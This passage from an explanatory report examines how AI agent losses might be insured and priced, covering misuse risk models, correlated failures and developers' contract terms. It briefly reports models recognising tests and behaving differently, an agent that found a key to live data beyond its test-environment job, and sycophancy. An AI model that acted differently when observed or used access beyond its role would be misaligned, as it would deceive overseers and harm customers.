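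Xu and colleagues also applied their method to 1,000 real coding records to see which tasks a person should have reviewed before the agent went ahead. Their rule required a review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. It selected 19% of the tasks and cut the average loss in the worst 5% by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler rule that flagged every deletion, database change and financial action selected 26% of the tasks and left that average at $5,018. More accurate premiums alone did not reduce the average loss in the worst 5%.

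The actions in those records were real, but the losses were hypothetical. The researchers assigned each task an imaginary customer with assets of a certain value, and assumed how much of a loss a review would prevent. Nobody interrupted a running agent, so the 72% depends heavily on those assumptions. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but started from a sheet that already contained suggested answers. In the reviewed sheet, the reasoning behind the loss is marked as fully sound in only 54% of cases and partly sound in the rest. Xu and colleagues present their results as a way to compare policies, and say the results should not be used as final insurance rates.

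In simulations, a $2,000 deductible with a $500,000 cap reduced the expected claim on a financial task from $75,200 to $33,800. It reduced the expected claim on a coding task only from $2,900 to $2,700, because coding losses rarely reached the cap. Raising λ, the charge for tail risk, from 0.3 to 1 increased the share of simulated periods in which premiums covered claims and administration from 24% to 80%, but fewer customers were willing to buy.

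The method also needs many records of similar work. A mathematical result in the paper implies that the number needed grows with the number of features that describe a task. An agent with a fixed job and limited permissions might build up enough records, but a general-purpose agent probably would not. Xu and colleagues therefore think insurers should cover defined roles, such as code maintenance, and exclude unrestricted agents.

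### Scenario models of deliberate misuse

A business can test its agent on ordinary work and keep records of what it does. Neither helps much with a criminal who uses a model to attack someone else. For such cases, researchers at the organisation SaferAI and elsewhere have built scenario models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks. The basic formula is

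expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several steps, such as getting into a network and gaining control of more of its machines. Every step included in the risk model is assumed to be necessary, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success in the previous one. To use invented figures, suppose that 100 groups each make 40 attempts a year and that each successful attack causes $400,000 of damage. If an attack has six steps, each with a 50% chance of success, about 1.6% of attempts would succeed and the expected damage would be $25 million a year. If AI raised the chance at each step to 60%, about 4.7% would succeed and the expected damage would triple to about $75 million.

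Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack. They ranked attackers from level 1, amateurs, to level 5, the most capable states.

| Attack | Attacker's level | Target | Estimated effect of 2025 AI on expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fake business emails | 1 | Companies with money or valuable data | Largest rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Companies with money or valuable data | Rise |
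| Stealing access to sell to other criminals | 2 | Companies with money or valuable data | Rise |
| Flooding an online service with traffic | 3 | Companies with money or valuable data | Rise |
| Ransomware | 3 | Small companies | Rise |
| Ransomware | 3 | Large companies | Fall |
| Sabotage | 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Rise |
| Sabotage | 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Rise |
| Espionage | 5 | Government, defence and communications | Fall |

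For each attack, the researchers first estimated the damage without useful AI, using crime reports, case studies and expert review. They then tied the factors in the formula to Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. In essence, they asked experts how many attackers there would be, or how likely a given step would be to succeed, if an AI could solve every task up to a certain level of difficulty.

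Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. A full set for this one attack would have needed 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers left out steps that were already at least 85% likely to succeed.

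They linked the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. A benchmark score at the top changes the estimates for the factors below it, which are combined to estimate the annual damage. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they picked one expert for each trial and drew every factor from that expert's ranges. This kept a pessimist's high estimates together in the same trial, so the final distribution shows how much the experts disagreed.

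For the other eight attacks, the researchers replaced the human experts with five experts simulated by Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware attack, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates.

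The headline result, that AI added risk in seven of the nine cases, therefore rests mainly on simulated opinion. The two falls may partly be an effect of the method. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

In an invented example, the damage without AI has a lowest value of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million and a highest value of $21 million, so the average is $5 million. A simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely value to $3 million, but gives a highest value of only $5 million. The average falls to $3 million, even though the estimate for a typical attack has risen. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often narrowed the ranges like this, though the experts also predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

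Human experts' estimates can be unreliable too. One expert gave the same estimates however difficult the benchmark task was, and another gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it. The model also assumes that attackers can bypass all of a developer's safeguards and that defenders do not improve, which would make its damage estimates too high. But experts may not allow enough for rare disasters when they estimate an average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the models can help people compare risks and find where they disagree.

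Surveys can cover more kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk might be over five years. Such estimates can help a government set priorities, but a developer needs to know how much harm its own model adds.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate how much a model would add to the harm from cyberattacks. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If a model increased the damage by 1% (an invented figure), it would add $5 billion a year, or $1 billion to $10 billion across that range. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, 1% of which is $166 million. The paper treats the FBI figure as a minimum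 because many victims never report the crime.

They also multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower for access restricted to trusted users, and potentially higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. They chose illustrative values for their cyber model. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to give a number.

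*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no agreed best method for estimates of this kind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods, without defining them.

A developer can't work out what to put in its risk register from the added damage alone, even if that estimate is good, because it may have to pay for only part of the damage. Attackers may use a rival's model, and victims may be unable to prove which model the attackers used or that its developer was at fault. As an invented example, if AI added $5 billion of damage a year, one developer's model had a part in a fifth of it, and courts made the developer pay for 1% of that fifth, its expected bill would be $10 million a year. If courts made it pay for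 10%, the bill would be $100 million, even if the model and the number of attacks stayed the same.

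## Where do the methods of other large projects fail for AI?

When builders budget for risk, they assume that past projects resemble the next one, that the finished structure has a known use, and that most losses happen independently. They also assume that every loss has a practical maximum and that an inspection shows how the structure will behave in service. These assumptions are only roughly true of a bridge, and for a general-purpose AI model, any of them can be wrong enough to make a price for the risk useless.

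### Prices that go out of date

The research group METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

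| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 10 times | About 1,000 times |

At the faster rate, the agents in use at the end of a one-year insurance policy would have ten times the horizon of the agents the insurer priced. Insurers are slow to correct the price using claims, because useful data can take a year or more to reach the people who set the price, according to Trout and colleagues.

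A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean larger losses. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but customers then trust it with more consequential tasks. Trout and colleagues see signs of both effects. On their rough index, harmful incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Over the same years, the largest claims grew. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund in 2022, which led to a small claim. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, later sued Google, alleging that it lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements by Google's AI search feature.

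In the pricing example, the customer's agents make one $50,000 error in every 100,000 tasks, an expected loss of $0.50 a task. If the error rate fell by 80% and the average error became ten times as expensive, the expected loss would double to $1 a task, but an insurer that watched only the number of incidents would cut the price.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how fast a failure rate can change in real work. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated failure rate of OpenAI's agents fell from 77% in March to 54% in October. If every failure cost the same, a price based on March's rate would have been 43% too high by October.

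AI development may be speeding up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders can't check this well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

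The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. If he is right, prices go out of date more slowly than the table suggests. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is still a large change within the term of a one-year policy.

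One remedy is to use shorter terms and set the price again at each renewal, but a new test can be too imprecise to set a new price. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating the technical tests about every quarter, during which the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of ten. However, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a METR estimate for a single model that ranged from 5 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, that range equals more than a year of progress.

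Rare errors raise a similar difficulty, because confirming an error rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free tests, and the customer in the example does only 250,000 tasks in a quarter. Short terms also create a risk for the customer, which may have promised its clients a fixed price for years but knows the cost of its cover for only three months.

### One model, many uses

An engineer designs a bridge for a stated load and its use stays the same, but a business may use the same general model to summarise letters and to change a payment system. Failure rates differ widely between tasks, even within one company's research work. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

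The amount at stake varies even more. In the scenarios of Xu and colleagues, a customer whose agents mainly look things up exposes $2,000 of assets on average, while one whose agents run financial operations exposes $250,000. Warning signs can even reverse from one use to another. Many high-impact actions often indicate danger in coding, whereas a customer service agent may fail after doing very little because company policy stopped it from acting.

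The best available repair is to price a defined role, as Xu and colleagues recommend, and not a model. If the largest possible claim and the scale of the features stay fixed, the number of records that would be enough for reliable pricing grows roughly in proportion to

d ÷ Δ²

where d is the number of features that describe a task, and Δ is how much those features can improve the price. Twice as many features require about twice as many records. If the features are half as informative, the insurer needs four times as many. A general-purpose agent has no agreed list of features, so d has no clear limit. A program could compress everything the agent does into a few numbers, but then neither the customer nor a claims adjuster could tell which activities the price covered.

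Some information does seem to carry over between roles. Xu and colleagues set prices without using data from one type of customer, then tested the prices on that type. The average error was 69% lower than with a single flat price for financial customers, and at least 93% lower for each of the other three types. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the same rules to assign hypothetical losses to every type, and a new role could go wrong in ways those rules leave out.

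An agent's role needs technical limits as well as a description in the contract. The PocketOS agent was assigned coding work in a test environment, but it found a key to live data. Other roles widen gradually, as when a support agent starts answering questions about investments. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers give insurers anonymised data on the kinds of output a customer's agents produce, which would show when a role had widened. Customers may not want to share that much about their business.

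Pricing by role leaves out some of the uses that make a general model valuable. Xu and colleagues exclude open-ended exploration, agents that improve themselves and agents that create new goals as they work. Pricing by role also helps customers more than developers, because a customer can list the jobs it gives its agents, while a developer is exposed to every job its customers invent.

### Faults that strike every customer at once

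Project budgets already allow for one cause affecting several costs, but with AI a single cause can affect thousands of businesses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the market for model access, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable for all its users, then reversed the update a week later because many of them found the model sycophantic. Researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Most known flaws of this kind were discovered through such research rather than large attacks, so there is little evidence of what a serious shared failure would cost.

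A formula shows why a larger number of customers does not solve the problem. Suppose that a shared failure happens with probability q in a year. The average customer loses μ₀ in an ordinary year and μ₁ in a year with a shared failure. With N customers, and a variance of σ² for each customer's loss within either kind of year,

variance of the average loss = σ² ÷ N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The part with N shrinks as customers join. The rest stays the same, however many there are.

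In a larger version of the pricing example, 1,000 customers each have a million tasks a year, an expected loss of $500,000 and a premium of $735,000. Adding a 2% yearly chance of a shared failure that costs every customer $5 million (again, invented figures) raises each customer's expected loss by only $100,000, to $600,000. But it raises the standard deviation of the average loss from about $5,000 to about $700,000, and that figure would still be about $700,000 with a million customers.

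The party that covers these customers collects $735 million a year and pays out about $500 million in an ordinary year. In a year with a shared failure, it owes another $5 billion, for a total of $5.5 billion. If it recalculated each customer's premium to include this risk, the price would rise to about $1.05 million, but a year's premiums would still cover less than a fifth of that total. If it kept the original price and saved the $235 million left over from each ordinary year, it would need about 20 years to save enough, and there is a 33% chance that a shared failure would come sooner.

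Xu and colleagues prove more generally that adding customers cannot bring a company's chance of ruin below q if its assets per customer are clearly below the average loss in a shared failure.

Using several models reduces the danger. Trout and colleagues report that most companies that build applications keep another developer's model as a backup, and that each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways. A backup is most useful in an outage, when the failure is obvious. It is less useful if a faulty model keeps giving plausible answers, or if an attack works on every developer's models.

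The parties can also cap the total payout for a shared failure. In the example, a cap of $200 million would keep all payments within the $735 million of premiums, but each customer would recover only $200,000 of its $5 million unless an industry pool or a government paid more. The contract would also have to define what counts as one failure. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars of insurance depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. An AI contract would need to specify, for example, whether a thousand similar wrong answers caused by one bad dataset count as one failure.

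### Losses with no usable maximum

IT projects have fat-tailed overruns, but an owner can limit the spending by cancelling the project, whereas harm to outsiders has no such limit. Trout and colleagues list AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of human control over AI among the possible catastrophes. For scale, they note that the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone.

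Suppose the developer covers its 1,000 customers and would also have to pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe involving its model. The table uses three invented probabilities and leaves out the shared failure from the previous example.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss from it | Total with $500 million of ordinary losses | Catastrophe's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $600 million | 17% |
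| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10.5 billion | 95% |

A tenfold difference in the estimated probability of a catastrophe changes its price tenfold. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, ordinary errors hardly affect the total, however carefully they are measured.

Experience can't settle the disagreement in time to be useful. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the chance of a decade without one would be 99.9%. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be 99%, so a safe decade would barely help distinguish the two figures. Expert judgement doesn't settle the disagreement either. Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold even on cyberattacks, which are far more familiar than a $10 trillion catastrophe.

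A liability cap makes the price usable again. If the developer owed at most $1 billion, the same three probabilities would give expected losses of $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. These would still differ by factors of ten, but even the largest would be small compared with $500 million. The remaining $9.999 trillion in losses would fall on the victims and whoever chose to help them.

Rough probabilities can still help a developer choose safeguards. A measure that halved the chance of the catastrophe would save an expected $50 million, $500 million or $5 billion a year, depending on which of the three probabilities was right. If it cost $20 million a year, it would be worth buying at any of them. If it cost $1 billion a year, it would be worth buying only if the developer believed the highest.

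### Tests that a model may recognise

Tests of a customer's current system could plausibly replace much of the missing loss history. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear insurers, who were pricing accidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers, measured by claims as a share of premiums, widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues attribute this to some insurers selecting and supervising customers better, though they acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm.

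The nuclear precedent fits AI imperfectly. Reactors change slowly, and the private insurers' liability had a limit. A reactor also runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, whereas AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently than they would in real work.

If a model recognises a share r of its tests and makes no errors in those, then

measured error rate = true error rate × (1 − r)

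Suppose r is 80% and the true rate is one costly error in 20,000 tasks. The tests would show one in 100,000. The million-task customer's expected loss would appear to be $500,000 a year when it was actually $2.5 million, and a premium of $735,000 would cover less than a third of the true expected loss.

More tests of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number without correcting the error. If the model recognised 80% of 300,000 error-free tests as tests, only the other 60,000 would be informative, and they could rule out only error rates above about 1 in 20,000.

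The formula describes an extreme case. Recognising a test does not help a model that cannot do the task, so the bias should be smaller for arithmetic mistakes than for forbidden shortcuts. A model might also take more risks in a test because it concludes that nothing there is real, which would make the measured rate too high. Nobody can assume that one correction works for every model and task.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to detect by building them from a customer's real files and past tasks. They can also compare test results with what happens after deployment. If the example customer's true error rate were five times the measured one, it would have about 12 costly errors in its first quarter instead of the expected two or three. The underestimate would be obvious within months, provided that someone noticed the errors. For a loss expected once in 50 years, the same comparison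 would reveal almost nothing. Hard limits on what an agent can do are more dependable for such rare losses, because they work whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

### Proving what caused a loss

A correct price doesn't help if nobody can tell who should pay for a loss. Suppose a developer agrees to pay for losses caused by faults in its model, but not for those caused by a customer's settings or a user's instructions. An agent then deletes the wrong files. The model may have misread a clear request, the customer may have given the agent too much access, or the user may have asked for something ambiguous. The loss may also have happened only because several of these occurred together.

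Trout and colleagues describe how an investigator could separate the causes of an accident. She would run the same prompts on the developer's model without the customer's software, then check any extra training data, the documents the agent retrieved, and the customer's standing instructions. This requires detailed logs from before the accident. Even with logs, she probably couldn't reproduce an error that happens once in 100,000 tasks, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If text on a website diverted the agent, the website may have changed since. Researchers can also examine a model's internal processing, but they disagree about how reliable the methods are, and developers have trade secrets and security to protect.

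Weak evidence lowers the price of cover without lowering the customer's losses. Xu and colleagues' loss formula includes an evidence score, which is high for a payment or a database change and lower for bad advice that a person later followed. With an expected loss of $500,000, the customer could expect to recover $450,000 at a score of 0.9 and $150,000 at a score of 0.3, before any deductible or limit. At the lower score, it would bear the other $350,000.

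A contract can require both sides to keep logs, but Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation. For small losses, the parties may do better with a rule that applies regardless of cause, as drilling companies do when each pays for damage to its own property. An AI developer could, for example, pay half of any documented loss up to $50,000. Each side would sometimes pay for losses the other caused, but neither would have to spend more on experts than the loss was worth.

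### The losses that can still be priced

The methods of other large projects still work for AI losses that are frequent, modest and bounded. Trout and colleagues list improper refunds, leaked customer data, poor financial advice and deleted code among the losses that a healthy insurance market should be able to handle. Some of these losses can also be very large or hit many customers at once, so the methods work for them only when permissions, transaction limits and backups keep each loss small and mostly independent of the others.

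When losses are frequent, a wrong price soon becomes obvious. The 1,000 customers in the example would have about 2,500 costly errors in a normal quarter, with a standard deviation of 50. If a new version of the model raised the error rate by 10%, there would be about 250 more, far too many to be due to chance. The party covering the errors could raise the price at the next renewal, and the quarter's $184 million of premiums would cover the extra $12.5 million in claims.

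## What do developers' contracts with customers say now?

Under the largest developers' standard business terms, the customer bears almost all of the frequent, modest losses that a developer could price. The one risk the developers promise to cover without limit is a copyright infringement lawsuit against the customer.

Developers revise these terms often. OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products, date from 13 November. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no version date. Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to companies, has AI terms from May 2026 or later and general terms dated 12 October.

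Second-hand summaries of these documents can be wrong. ConductAtlas has quoted OpenAI's business terms as setting a $100 minimum on its liability cap, but the agreement OpenAI published in May 2025 has no such minimum. Google has a $25,000 minimum, but only for Bare Metal Solution, a separate cloud service.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claims over outputs | Covered, with six exceptions | Covered for paid use, with exceptions | Covered for unmodified outputs of listed paid services |
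| Accuracy of outputs | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Most the developer owes for other losses | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to that cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities | Indemnities, fraud |
| Claims the customer must cover | Those about its applications, inputs or outputs, or its misuse of the service | Those about its inputs, or its misuse of the service | Those about its data or applications, or its misuse of the service |
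| Actions by agents | Customer responsible | Customer responsible for all activity under its account | Customer "solely responsible" |

Microsoft has taken a similar approach. In September 2023 it promised to defend paying customers against copyright claims over the outputs of its Copilot assistants, and it later extended the promise to OpenAI models sold through its cloud. Its standard customer agreement has capped liability for a subscription at 12 months' payments per incident, except for its duty to defend.

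These terms apply to customers that do not negotiate. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer's order form takes priority over the standard text, so a large customer may have obtained better terms.

### Copyright claims

Suppose a publisher sues a customer because advertising copy written by a model closely resembles one of the publisher's books. The customer promptly tells the developer and lets it run the defence. The developer chooses the lawyers and pays the judgment or any settlement it has approved. Anthropic and Google also cover claims that their use of training data infringed copyright.

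The exceptions are considerable. All three developers exclude claims over outputs that the customer knew or should have known would infringe, and trademark claims over outputs used in trade. OpenAI and Google exclude customers that switched off filters or ignored citations. Anthropic excludes claims over the use of a patented invention contained in an output, so a company that manufactures a device designed by Claude bears the patent risk.

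The exceptions for edited text could affect more customers. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. Google covers only unmodified outputs. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, applying only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes. If a customer rewrote the last page of a ten-page text and a publisher complained about the first, Anthropic would still seem to owe a defence, while OpenAI could argue it owed nothing. Most businesses edit a model's output and put it into their own products, so a strict reading of OpenAI's exception would leave many ordinary uses uncovered.

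Coverage also depends on which product the customer uses. OpenAI excludes test versions and a feature that creates synthetic voices. Google excludes models it offers under separate terms and publishes a list of the services it covers. In April 2026 that list included generally available versions of Gemini and of the image and video models Imagen and Veo (Google Cloud, 2026). As a condition of its indemnity, Microsoft has required customers that build their own applications on OpenAI's models to test them for copied material and keep the results.

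Developers have good reasons to accept this risk before other risks. They choose the training data, which customers can't inspect, and they can buy licences and filter outputs that repeat a source too closely. Rights holders would probably sue the developer anyway, and a developer that runs its customers' defence can prevent a poorly argued case from setting a precedent against it.

A developer can also estimate rough limits on the cost by counting the works involved. US law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over about 480,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The legal range for that many books runs from $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement equals about eight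 days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The settlement is only an indirect guide to what the indemnities might cost. By then the authors' case was only about how Anthropic had obtained the books, because the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought copies was fair use. No customer was a defendant, and the settlement did not release claims about outputs. A claim over one customer's outputs would normally involve far fewer works. The US maximum in statutory damages for ten works would be $1.5 million, although a rights holder can instead claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits, which have no fixed maximum.

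Many customers can also face copyright claims at once, for example after a ruling that a model's training was unlawful. The developer would then be the obvious main defendant, so indemnifying its customers would probably add less to its costs than you would expect from the number of customers.

### Wrong answers and the liability cap

None of the three developers promises that a model's answers will be correct. Anthropic requires customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Google warns that outputs may be inaccurate and forbids clinical use. In May 2025 OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all important respects, but a customer could use that promise to complain about a wrong answer only if the documentation had promised correct answers.

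If a developer is liable anyway, the cap applies:

developer's maximum payment = fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months

OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits. Anthropic adds lost data and the cost of a substitute service, two of the most likely losses when an agent fails.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's liability caps treat serious fault differently. OpenAI's cap does not protect a party that was grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same wording from the version in force since January. The only exception to Anthropic's cap is for indemnities, though the cap applies only as far as the law allows.

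In a hypothetical case, a customer pays a developer $4 million a year and faces a $50 million claim over an AI agent's error unrelated to copyright.

| Circumstances | Developer pays | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer broke a duty, and the loss counts as direct | Up to $4 million | At least $46 million |
| The same, but the customer joined three months ago | Up to $1 million | At least $49 million |
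| Developer broke no duty, or the loss counts as indirect | Nothing | $50 million |
| Developer was grossly negligent, under OpenAI's terms | Up to $50 million | Possibly nothing |

So unless the developer was grossly negligent, the customer bears at least $46 million of the $50 million loss. It will often bear all of it, because a developer that promised nothing about accuracy doesn't breach the contract when its model makes a mistake. If the claim had a 1% chance of arising in a year, the expected loss would be $500,000 for that year. Under the cap, the developer would bear at most $40,000 of that, and the remaining $460,000 or more would belong in the customer's risk register.

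The liability cap depends on how much the customer spends rather than on how much damage the agent could do. In an invented example, a firm that pays $20,000 a year for an agent with access to its bank account could recover at most $20,000, even if the agent sent $2 million to the wrong supplier.

A customer can owe more than the original claim because it also indemnifies the developer. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers had to defend OpenAI against third-party claims related to their applications, inputs or outputs, and the cap did not limit this duty. If the victim in the $50 million example also sued OpenAI, the customer could owe the full $50 million plus OpenAI's legal costs. OpenAI's indemnity for customers covered only intellectual property claims.

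Google's terms seem about as broad. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google classifies outputs as the customer's data, and customers must cover claims arising from their data. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims about their inputs and about uses that break its rules, but not every claim about an output. They owe nothing to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, or breach of the law or the agreement.

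### Actions by agents

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can spend a user's money. OpenAI's November terms make users responsible for whatever Dots do or share on their behalf, including purchases. Users must set limits, review the agents' actions and watch their own accounts. If something goes wrong, they must raise it promptly with the bank or payment company. If a user asks for 10 printers and the agent orders 100, the user is responsible for all 100 and has to rely on the shop or the payment company to reverse the sale.

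Google added terms for agents on 8 April 2025, according to its change log (Google Cloud, 2026). Customers are now "solely responsible" for what an agent does, for the systems they let it access and for supervising it. Google also specifies that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output". This could matter a good deal because Google's copyright indemnity covers generated output. The indemnity may apply if an agent writes a text that infringes copyright, but if the agent copies a protected photograph from one website to another, Google could argue that the copying was an action and refuse to pay.

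In October 2026, Google extended its rules on prohibited uses to agents. Customers must now also cover claims that result from breaking those rules with an agent, ConductAtlas reports.

Anthropic's main terms have no clause specifically about agents, but customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts. Customers must also decide whether a person should review an output before anyone uses it. Anthropic's copyright indemnity excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other companies' technology, which an agent almost always works through.

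The terms on agents only partly follow the rule that whoever controls a risk should carry it. Only the developer can change how often a model misuses the access a customer gives it, but under these terms the developer owes little or nothing when that happens.

Some companies that sell finished agents promise more. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced a price of 99 cents for each enquiry that its agent Fin resolves, so the customer pays nothing for a failed attempt. In 2025 it also advertised a performance guarantee worth up to $1 million. Such promises are easier to make when the agent has one narrow job and both sides can count its successes. But payment by results mainly protects the customer from paying for useless work. If an agent wrongly gave a shopper a $400 refund and the shopper was satisfied, the customer would lose the $400 and might also owe the 99 cents.

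### How common are these terms?

The most widely quoted figures come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Olga Mack reported them in a March 2025 post for CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and computing. In TermScout's data, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. A third indemnified customers against intellectual property claims, and 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws.

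On these figures, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are more generous than most AI vendors about copyright, but cap their own liability as most do. The percentages count clauses regardless of their value, so a cap of one month's fees counts the same as a cap of ten years' fees. TermScout sells contract ratings, which gives it an interest in showing that contracts vary in quality.

ConductAtlas gives a larger count, listing 281 of 343 platforms as having the same type of clause as OpenAI's exceptions to its liability cap. This count is less useful because the category seems to cover almost any clause about liability. The examples beside it include a notice from the retailer Target to shoppers in New Jersey and a disclaimer from Teladoc about medical information on linked websites.

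### A cap after a mass software failure

A dispute over ordinary software shows how little of a customer's loss a liability cap might cover when one fault hits thousands of customers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled roughly 7,000 flights and put its loss at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, which would be less than 2% of the loss Delta claimed.

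Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October. Its claims included gross negligence and computer trespass, and it alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had first tested the update on a single machine. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of the case to proceed, so CrowdStrike could not use the contract to end it early. Because a judge assumes at that stage that the alleged facts are true, the ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent or that Delta could recover more than the cap.

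An OpenAI customer could try the same argument, since OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence. The argument would be strongest if OpenAI had sent every customer an update without testing it. It would be much weaker after a single bad decision by an agent, because OpenAI warns customers that its models make mistakes and tells them to supervise agents. Anthropic's contract has no such exception, so a customer would have to rely on the law to override the cap.

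An AI developer's customers would also have difficulty bringing a case like Delta's. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions. If a shared failure harmed 1,000 customers, each would have to bring its own claim. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI would group similar claims into batches of up to 50 if the same lawyers brought at least 25 of them within 90 days. Arbitrators' decisions are usually confidential, so later customers might never learn how an arbitrator interpreted the cap.

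Liability caps give the developer less protection from a shared failure than from a single claim. Each customer can recover at most a year's fees. But if a faulty model harmed every customer and each proved a direct loss at least that large, the developer could owe its entire revenue for the past 12 months.

### When the government withdraws a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). For 19 days, customers that had built products on those models had to switch to something else or stop.

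Under its published terms, Anthropic would owe affected customers nothing for the interruption. It may suspend all or part of its service if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from supplying a customer, and it accepts no liability for any resulting loss. A separate clause excuses both sides from failures caused by events beyond their reasonable control. The terms are undated, so the wording in June may have been different. Some large customers had probably also negotiated their own terms.

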